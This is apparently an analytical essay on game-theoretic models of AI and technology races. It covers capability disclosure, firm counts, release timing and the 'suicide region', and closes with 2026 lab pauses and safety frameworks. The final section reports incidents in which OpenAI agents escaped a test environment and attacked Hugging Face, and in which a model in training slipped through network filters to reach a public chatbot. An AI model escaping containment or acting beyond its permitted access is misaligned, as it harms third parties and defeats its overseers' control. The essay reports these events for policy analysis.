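In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even by a tiny margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state with score k facing a rival with score k′ wins with probability

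1/(1 + exp(−m(k − k′))).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 percent when m is 5 and 73 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Consider two states that know they are equally capable. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of its rival is worth sE. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the half of cases in which it wins. Setting sEmε/4 equal to ε/2 gives

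s = 2/(mE),

again up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the two states are completely safe if m is 2.2 or less. At an m of 10, their safety level is only 0.22.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when both states know the gap between them, calculated by solving the model's equations with enmity set to 0.9.

| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Higher score always wins |
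|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Publishing capabilities therefore leads states to take greater risks if they discover they are close, and to compete less if they discover they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that either effect can be larger. In their worked example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publishing capabilities lowers the average risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6.

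As m falls from a high level, closely matched states that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because each gains much less by cutting corners on safety. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that expect to be well behind, and a moderate fall in m hardly changes their chances.

A high m is not enough by itself to make disclosure harmful. When the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give almost exactly the same risk, 49.5 percent, with and without disclosure in this example. If µ is 2, disclosure raises the risk from 30 to 38 percent. If µ is 1, it lowers the risk slightly, from 65 to 63 percent. Disclosure is therefore most harmful when small leads are decisive and capabilities vary widely. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition that would require µ to exceed about 2.8 at this enmity, but about 1.44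 is enough.)

The race never becomes safer on average when a state learns its own capability. In the same example, the risk is 20 percent if neither state knows its capability. A state that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting safety would change who wins, and it knows that its rival has the same doubt.

These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. When winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, two states that know nothing about their capabilities cut their safety level by 45 percent in this example, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 percent.

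Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet Union exaggerated its production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force came to believe that the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated real capability. It showed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme.

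Both cases show that states sped up, but not how much safety they gave up. The missile case is also weak evidence for disclosure, because the United States learned the truth and still built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The history of the atomic bomb fits the argument about decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed and success looked more likely, secrecy and spending increased. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is safer for information about capabilities to be open early in a field's development and private near the end. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid progress could make states take risks for an advantage that does not exist.

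### Dividing resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that shifts resources from speed to safety makes its AGI less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but it delays AGI and is less likely to reach it first. The researchers find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the industry's total speed and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

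A simplified race with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each of n firms has resources R and puts a share σ of them into speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of σR per unit of time, and its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability σ. If the AGI is safe, the winner gets 2 and the others get nothing. A catastrophe costs every firm 1. The discount rate is 1 per unit of time. In the equilibrium where all firms choose the same share,

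(5n − 2)Rσ² + (6 − 2(n − 1)R)σ = 2.

The table gives the resulting risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

| Firms | Each firm has 1 unit | Each firm has 4 units | Firms share a pool of 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 28.3% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 36.5% | 35.2% |

The last column shows the effect of dividing a fixed pool. A single firm that owns the whole pool accepts a risk of 23 percent, compared with 35 percent for eight firms that share it. The single firm still takes a substantial risk because it wants the prize sooner, whereas in the race between teams, speed had no value without a rival.

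Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size they race even though they expect a loss. Market size most plausibly means the number of firms, because UChicago Harris (2026), reporting on work by two of its own faculty members, ties the results to how many firms compete.

In the simplified race, firms expect to gain when AGI arrives if there are two of them, break even if there are four (the critical number), and lose if there are eight. With eight firms and one unit of resources each, each firm has an expected loss of 0.15, although none would lose anything if nobody raced. A firm that put nothing into speed would have a larger expected loss, 0.26, because the other seven would continue and could cause a catastrophe that hurt it too. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors,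 gives UChicago Harris the same explanation for why firms continue. Doubling the prize in this example raises the critical number from four to six, so more firms can race without expecting to lose.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they lower the risk of catastrophe in races below the critical size and raise it in races above that size. In the simplified race, giving each firm four units of resources instead of one lowers the risk with two firms, leaves it unchanged with four and raises it slightly with eight.

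Firms that expect to gain from AGI rush partly because waiting hurts them. More resources shorten the wait, so these firms can give up more speed for safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI want to postpone it, so each has a reason to hold back. That reason weakens when rivals have more resources, because holding back then delays AGI less.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous, even though it would slow them down. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough support to pursue both safety and capability. Such a policy requires knowing whether an industry is above or below the critical size, which depends on how much extra spending improves safety.

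The effect of extra firms also depends on whether they bring their own resources. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory keeps its own computers when others join. In the paper's illustrative calibration, two laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. Three put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent risk, and four put in 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. A common rule for three laboratories would reduce their risk from 75 percent to 6 percent.

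The models differ on whether one firm's caution slows its competitors. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, and a public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. But in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if one of several equal laboratories slows down slightly, the others follow only when the prize is large enough. With three laboratories, the prize must be more than 3 times what each laboratory would be worth without it, and with four, more than 8 times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

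### When more rivals mean less recklessness

An earlier paper by Mattias Polborn, the third author of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on their own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but they cause a catastrophe if they pass some unknown level. Whether that happens depends only on the choice of the player with the loosest restrictions.

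A player who is more careful than the loosest one loses strength without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level, and the most reckless player determines what it is. Suppose a catastrophe costs a player 1, and let π be the value of the prize to the most reckless player. If risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, Polborn calculates the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium as

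1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) · (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

where N is the number of players and α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest. With two players and α at 3, the chance is 0.7 percent if both value the prize at 0.01. If one of them values it at 0.1, the chance is 6.7 percent, however cautious the other is.

This formula gives a lower risk with more than two players. It ensures that no player gains from a small departure from the common level, but a player might still gain from a large one. For example, in a ten-player contest with π at 0.1 and α at 30, a player could loosen its restrictions by a tenth and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, which would be worth the added danger. The table adds a calculation that ensures no player gains from a departure of any size.

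| Players | Chance of catastrophe by Polborn's formula | Chance after ruling out larger departures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Risk is still highest with two players in this example, but adding more players lowers it much less than the formula implies. A single developer would take no avoidable risk, because it would win the prize anyway.

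Polborn's model disagrees with that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two differ on whom carelessness harms and when. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's low safety level does harm only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join. In Polborn's, a player who goes beyond the common level endangers itself whether or not it wins. That danger stays almost the same as more players join, while a slight gain in strength becomes less likely to decide the contest.

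Polborn's assumption suits a danger that any developer could unleash, while Armstrong and colleagues' assumption suits one that only the first successful system creates. Polborn's result also assumes that the most reckless player is no more reckless as players are added. If a third player who values the prize at 0.1 joins two who value it at 0.01, with α at 3, the risk rises from 0.7 to 6.1 percent. In practice, adding competitors could make it more likely that at least one is very reckless.

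### Seeing a rival's capability and seeing its restraint

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams can be in more danger when they know each other's capabilities, whereas in *Racing to Ruin*, seeing a rival stop limits how far both firms go. The results are compatible because a rival's capabilities and its decision to stop are different pieces of information, learned at different times.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn about capability, then each chooses its safety level once, without seeing the others' choices in time to respond. A team that discovers a close rival can protect itself only by cutting its own safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume the same timing, but in their model luck also affects the outcome.

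In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same speed, so each already knows how capable an active rival is. A firm that learns its rival has stopped is learning about the rival's conduct, and this makes it safer for the firm to stop too.

Two equally capable teams with an enmity of 0.9 show why the distinction matters. If the higher score always wins, both drop all precautions, disaster is certain, and each gets 0. If both were completely safe, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. Suppose each team could see the other reduce its safety and match the reduction before the race was decided. Cutting corners would then bring no advantage and would lower both teams' expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.55s, where s is their new shared safety level. Both could stay completely safe even if they knew they were equally capable. A close rival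 is therefore dangerous in this race because the other team can't see its safety choice in time to match it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that repeatedly observes the capabilities of its rival's released models can tell whether the rival is still pacing. Seeing the same information only once, before an irreversible choice about safety, could make the race more dangerous.

Neither Polborn nor Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model the disclosure of capabilities. In Polborn's model, players choose simultaneously, and complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium because a player gains nothing by being the only careful one. If players choose in turn and can see earlier choices, only the safest equilibrium remains, so seeing a rival's restraint helps in this model too.

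Monitoring laboratories does less good if it covers only part of what creates the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, requiring every laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories offset some of the benefit by raising the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which an inspector who checked only the safety share would miss.

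The same paper considers a much more radical kind of openness than telling rivals who is ahead, in which laboratories immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. This removes the lead itself, because each laboratory's research advances them all, and they slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. The period the paper models, from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lengthens from 18 to 69 months. The result requires complete and immediate publication, since a delay would restore part of the advantage of being first. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the paper leaves out.

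Tan finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival is close does the most harm when a small lead is likely to decide the outcome. An inspection that reveals each firm's exact position could therefore do harm near the end of a race, even if earlier inspections had helped. An inspector could instead report only whether a firm had stopped or was keeping to an agreed limit, which would give its rivals the assurance they need without telling them exactly how close the race was.

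## Racing to release first, or waiting for a rival to test the danger

A firm that has finished developing a technology still has to decide when to release it. If it suspects a hidden fault, it can release the technology at once and find out from experience, or wait and test. If the firm waits, a rival may take its customers, but the rival may also release first and reveal whether the technology is dangerous.

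Choi and colleagues include both effects in a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm either releases the technology in the first period or spends that period on beta testing, a private trial before release, and then decides whether to release. A test never finds a fault in a safe technology, but it may miss a fault in a dangerous one. Release always reveals a fault because a faulty technology does harm at once. The firm then withdraws it.

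A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe technology and pays a liability L if its technology proves faulty. When both firms are in the market, each earns or pays half as much, except that a firm that released a safe technology first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

### Releasing too early

Suppose that each technology has a 56 percent chance of being faulty, L is 1, and the two periods count equally. Tests find every fault, and a firm that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market. Releasing before testing has an expected first-period payoff of 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12. The firms would learn nothing from early release that they could not learn from a test, so two firms maximizing their joint profit would both wait.

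A competing firm also considers its market share. Releasing first gives it 30 percentage points more than an equal split, but only if both technologies are safe, because otherwise at least one firm will not be selling in the second period. If the faults are unrelated, the probability that both technologies are safe is 19 percent, and the expected gain is 0.06. If the technologies are identical, the probability is 44 percent and the expected gain is 0.13, which outweighs the loss of 0.12.

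The table gives a firm's payoffs, calculated from the model's formulas. A correlation of 0 means the two technologies' faults are unrelated, and 1 means that either both technologies are faulty or neither is.

| Correlation | Both wait | Firm releases alone | Firm waits, rival releases | Both release early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.283 | both wait |
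| 0.5 | 0.282 | 0.257 | 0.187 | 0.222 | both wait, or both release early |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.232 | 0.088 | 0.160 | both release early |

With identical technologies, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. At a correlation of 0.5, they face an assurance game, in which a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do the same. The rival's release makes releasing more attractive, partly because the two firms then share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in the assurance game to fear of missing out.

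Similarity matters much less when faults are rare. If each technology has a 10 percent chance of a fault, the chance that both are safe is 81 percent when the faults are unrelated and 90 percent when the technologies are identical, so the gain from being first is large in either case.

### Waiting for the rival to go first

When tests can miss faults, a rival's release provides information about the danger. If the technologies are identical, the firm that waited learns from the release whether its own technology is dangerous, without any loss to itself.

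Suppose the technologies are identical, tests find only 85 percent of faults, and a firm that releases first keeps only 55 percent of the market. If one firm releases early, its payoff is 0.122 and the waiting firm's is 0.198. If both wait, each gets 0.142. Neither firm wants to release first, although an early release by one would raise their combined payoff from 0.285 to 0.320. Together they would gain because they would earn an extra period's profit if the technology were safe, and waiting would not reliably keep a faulty one off the market.

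The next table shows how the two assumptions interact. The technologies are identical throughout, with a 56 percent chance of a fault.

| Faults found by a test | Share kept by the first firm | Best for joint profit | What competitors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | wait | both release early |
| 100% | 55% | wait | both wait |
| 85% | 80% | release early | both release early |
| 85% | 55% | release early | both wait |

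Competition does not reduce joint profit in the two middle rows. It causes firms to release early when tests are good and being first pays well, and to delay when tests are poorer and being first pays little.

The chance of a fault matters too. Choi and colleagues set L at 1, weight the periods equally, and assume that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. Under these assumptions, when the chance of a fault is 56 percent, competition can cause early release only if the first firm keeps more than about 64 percent of the market. When the chance is 65 percent, the firm has to keep about 93 percent. If the chance is above 67 percent, competition can distort the timing only by delaying release, and if it is above 73 percent, nobody releases early, whether or not the firms compete.

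Similarity between firms' technologies generally makes both distortions, racing and waiting, more likely, because it raises both the gain from getting ahead of a rival and the value of watching that rival. Some firms would wait even if their technologies had nothing in common, because when a fault is more likely than not, a rival that releases early will probably have to withdraw and leave the market to the firm that waited.

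### What joint ownership corrects

In Choi and colleagues' joint-profit benchmark, the two firms coordinate their first-period releases but, unlike merged firms, don't share their test results. In the 85 percent example, at least one of the two separate tests misses a shared fault 28 percent of the time, and one miss is enough to put a faulty product on the market.

A merged owner could compare the two test results. The two tests would both miss the fault only about 2 percent of the time, so waiting would be worth 0.427 in total, compared with 0.320 for early release. The owner would wait, as the competitors do, but would be much less likely to release a faulty product afterwards. The apparently excessive delay in this example came from keeping test results private, and firms could share them without merging.

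Joint ownership does nothing about harm for which the owner is not liable. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's timing matches society's only when

harm to society / firm's liability = total benefit / firm's profit.

Suppose that a monopolist's customers gain as much as it does, a fault does 100 units of harm, and the monopolist is liable for 1 of them. With perfect tests, the monopolist releases before testing if the chance of a fault is below 50 percent, while a planner would do so only if the chance is below about 2 percent. Raising the liability to 50 units would give the monopolist the same threshold as the planner, if it could pay that much.

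Coordination could even make the public worse off. In the 85 percent example, two firms that coordinated but kept their tests private would release early. Waiting would be better for society if the harm from a fault exceeded about 1.1 times the technology's total benefit in one period. Competitors who wait for each other would then benefit the public unintentionally.

Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the advantage of being first, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download and run, and encouraging more varied research. They doubt that governments can change these conditions much, so they also see a case for regulating releases directly.

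A firm can learn from a rival's release only if the firms survive the fault and can withdraw the product. Waiting for a rival to find the danger offers no protection against a disaster that ends every firm's profits, because the firms would learn of the danger too late.

### The suicide region

Tan models a race to release a technology that might cause such a disaster. The technology is worth V and is safe with probability q. Releasing it costs I. The player that releases second gets a share S of the value, and a disaster costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

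first: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I,

second: SqV − (1 − q)D.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines. A player that chooses between them therefore ignores it, and prefers to be first whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)q).

But releasing is worth more than nothing only when

V > (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q).

Tan calls the range of values between these two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a player releases a technology despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival releases first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can race at an expected loss, but in their model market size is the cause.

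Suppose that q is 80 percent, I is 10, D is 100 and the second player gains nothing. Being first is better than being second when V exceeds 12.5, but release has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 37.5. If V is 30, the first player expects −6 and the second −20. If D were 500, they would expect −86 and −100, so being first would still be better by 14.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Being first beats being second above | Release pays above | A planner would release above | Second player's share that closes the region |
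|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 40% |
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 | 48% |

The planner in the fourth column counts both players' losses. A more damaging disaster widens the suicide region because it raises the value at which release becomes worthwhile but doesn't change the value at which the players start to race.

Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of being first. When D is 100 and the second player gets 40 percent, being first is better only once V exceeds 62.5. Release also becomes worthwhile at that threshold, which is the same as the planner's, so the suicide region disappears. An equal split would go too far, because the second player would get the same share without paying for the release. Each would then wait for the other, much as Choi and colleagues' firms do. Tan argues that some excess delay is acceptable because nobody knows q or D precisely.

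Tan proposes a treaty under which the winner shares its gains, but this treaty would be hard to enforce. Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate its rival militarily and economically, so the winner could break the treaty. A rival that foresaw this would have the same reason to race as before.

Tan's other remedy is a liability that falls only on the player that released the technology. A liability of twice D would restore the planner's threshold. The player would have to post the money before release, because there might be no court left to collect it afterwards. Tan concedes that no company or government could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and sees the measure as more useful against smaller disasters.

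The race gets worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player thinks its own release has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. If D is 100, the player prefers to release first when V exceeds 6.25. If D is above 200, it would release even a worthless technology rather than let its rival go first. A warning accident that convinced such players how large the danger is could therefore make them speed up.

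### Why greater danger has opposite effects

Fudenberg and Koh show that in the stopping models, a higher hazard at every level makes firms stop earlier. In Tan's model, a more severe disaster (a higher D) does not delay release. The results differ partly because a higher hazard makes disaster more likely, while a higher D only makes it worse.

In Tan's model, the race slows if disaster becomes more likely. When q, the probability that the technology is safe, falls from 80 to 50 percent, the value at which a player wants to be first rises from 12.5 to 20, because an unsafe technology brings no prize. An accident could therefore delay release if it made players less confident that their own technology was safe, but it would not if it only raised their estimate of the damage.

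What a player expects to happen if it holds back matters more. Tan compares being first with being second, so somebody releases in either case. In the suicide region, though, both players would do better if neither released. At a value of 30, each would get 0 instead of −6 or −20. Each would rather wait if it were sure the other would too, which makes this an assurance game.

The size of the disaster matters again if the rival might also wait. Suppose a player at V = 30 can release now or wait. With D at 100, waiting is better if the chance that the rival waits is above 70 percent. With D at 500, a chance above 14 percent is enough, so the greater danger makes restraint easier.

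A player may still have good reason to expect the worst. If the technology's value is rising, release will eventually become worthwhile. Each player wants to release just before its rival would, which can push the release date earlier until being first is no better than being second. Tan does not derive this sequence, but takes the thresholds from a single comparison at the moment of release, on the assumption that the race is already under way. According to Tan, players in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) choose before the race begins, and cooperation is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

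Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave like Tan's if they face a rival that will never stop. In the stationary example used earlier, racing against such a rival was worth 1.18 and stopping was worth 0.74. Doubling the hazard lowers these values to 0.54 and 0.43, so the firm still races. In the stopping models, danger leads a firm to stop because its rival can see it stop and will then want to stop too. In Tan's model, a player that sees its rival release can no longer prevent the disaster.

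### When waiting brings knowledge and the laggard can catch up

Waiting can also make deployment safer if research continues in the meantime. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of moving up in each period, so the state that is behind may catch up or overtake. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level of knowledge, deployment is safe and always succeeds.

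The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between the states. If there is a disaster, each gets −1. Since e is below 1, losing is always better than a disaster.

A safety improvement can backfire when two states are tied at the middle level. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up each period. An attempt with the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 45 percent chance of winning. An attempt with the powerful version nearly always ends the race, in either disaster or a win.

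If the powerful version has a 22 percent chance of disaster, both states can settle on the weaker one, and the race ends in disaster 9 percent of the time. Suppose that safety research cuts the 22 percent to 17. Each state now prefers the powerful version, and the risk for the whole race rises to 18 percent. The research makes the race safer only if it cuts the danger of the powerful version below about 8 percent. (These figures come from solving the model for tied states. Stafford and colleagues plot the case in which one state is ahead, where behaviour changes at about 17 and 20 percent.)

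Safety research can help with a smaller improvement when states are more hostile, because they are already using the powerful version. At an enmity of 0.6, tied states hold back from that version only if its chance of disaster is above about 34 percent. At 22 percent they deploy it, so any reduction in that chance makes them safer.

The effect of a gap between the states also depends on enmity. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, progress is slow, with a 1 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. The laggard's best version has an 11 percent chance of disaster in each attempt, while a state at the middle level can deploy a version with only a 1 percent chance. Both versions are assumed to have a 14 percent chance of ending the race in each attempt. The table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster in the safest equilibrium.

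| Enmity | One state behind | Both at the middle level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

The laggard waits when enmity is low but gambles when it is high, even though its attempt is far more likely to cause a disaster than to win. If it stayed out, it would almost certainly lose, with an expected payoff of about −0.88. When its own attempt ends the race, the result is a disaster 11 times in 14, but the average payoff is slightly better, at −0.79. If the laggard catches up, it can compete with a version it understands, and the danger falls sharply.

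Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a close race can be the most dangerous when small leads are decisive. Stafford and colleagues found the opposite for hostile states, because knowledge lets a state compete more safely as well as more effectively. A competitor too far behind to have a real chance of winning is less of a threat because it has little reason to gamble. Helping a very weak competitor can therefore make it dangerous before it becomes careful.

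This could tempt other countries to help a laggard catch up or to help the leader get further ahead. Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing this way and suggest that reducing enmity may work better, because in their model lower enmity never raises the risk. They also advise safety researchers to consider when to share their results with rival powers. Researchers may do better to hold back a small safety improvement to the most powerful version until it is large enough to outweigh the bolder behaviour it encourages, and work on the weaker version may do more good.

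## What AI developers have done, what they can see of each other, and what the law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their development in 2026, for days or weeks at a time, without waiting for anyone else. A joint slowdown remained only a proposal. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mechanism would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and credibly showed that they had slowed.

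In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that competition pressured each company and country not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

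### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, about 1,200 of its agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward), slowed other development and suspended work on its next model, Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

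80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* gives a different reason for the Astra pause: the model had turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

On September 20, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training restarted on October 1, this time with no internet connection, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The conditions for resuming concerned OpenAI's own systems and did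 not mention rivals.

Anthropic's slowdown began in September, when Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI within a day.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added steps that Anthropic would take alone. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough by January.

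As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Safety and security research with the new model can continue during the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports these details and adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

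| Step | Depends on rivals? | What ends it or brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No | OpenAI confirms its repair |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | No | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | 14 days pass |
| Evaluators inside the company | No | Each company admits them |
| Common limits on pace | Yes | Companies agree, with government support |
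| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer | Yes | Congress passes a law |
| International limits, up to a full pause | Yes | Governments agree |

The steps in the first four rows fit the rule for a single decision-maker better than any theory of rivalry. A company with a leak in its own containment is the first to face lawsuits and lost customers, so it can benefit from repairing the leak even if every rival carries on. In the stopping models, the danger instead comes from the frontier and affects all firms alike.

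Such pauses can cost a firm little. If its profit grows by 50 percent a year with its capability, and a pause permanently delays its progress by the length of the pause, then by a rough calculation eleven days cost about 1.5 percent of later profit and six weeks cost about 6 percent. Each pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than that many percentage points.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Lifland, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since a six-week delay can affect which developer leads without much changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

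Anthropic's shares rose despite the delay, closing 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. This is poor evidence that investors reward restraint, because funds tracking a set of global share indexes had to buy the stock that same day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

The 14-day wait is also too short to change much by itself. If a new generation of models takes six months and research stopped during the wait, 14 days would lower a firm's top speed by about 7 percent. In the pacing example with safety advancing at half of full speed, a 7 percent cut for both firms would lower the two cutoffs only from 0.5 to 0.43 and from 1.0 to 0.86. A 60-day wait would cut the top speed by a quarter, like the speed limit considered earlier, which halved both cutoffs. These effects are upper limits, because research would continue with older models during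 the wait.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" to replace case-by-case decisions.

### Written stopping conditions, and clauses about competitors

In their safety frameworks, the companies state in advance what should make them stop. If a model reaches the level of danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the corresponding standard.

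The same framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours paraphrases this more harshly than the original, as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

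Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind capability. Version 3 (February 2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic is in the lead. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its security levels as recommendations for the industry, because one company's protection does little for society if others do not match it.

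Such clauses are reasonable if the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful. In that case, a company that keeps strict safeguards while a rival is reckless loses business without making anyone much safer, as in Polborn's model. But a firm that doubts its rivals' restraint can also see from these clauses that the rivals may abandon their promises after the first defection.

Threatening to match a rival's carelessness can deter the rival from being careless. In the example of two equally capable teams, both stayed completely safe when each could match the other's cut in safety before the race was decided. OpenAI's clause applies later, once the rival has released its system and collected some of the reward. The clause would be a stronger deterrent if companies could see one another's safeguards weaken during development.

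OpenAI has since moved towards conditions that apply earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process that it expected to slow releases.

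### What one company can see of another

Releases are the easiest thing to observe, but they are weak evidence of whether a company has stopped. A company that halts all development today can keep releasing finished models for months. Anthropic released two models on November 9, in the same month that the postponed pretraining was due to begin.

A long gap between releases is also weak evidence that a company has stopped developing models. Anthropic's releases of September 22 and November 9 were about seven weeks apart. If an active company released models at random with that average gap, it would still go 21 weeks without a release about 5 percent of the time. A rival that waited that long would know only that the company had stopped releasing models, not that it had stopped developing them, because it could be keeping stronger models for its own use.

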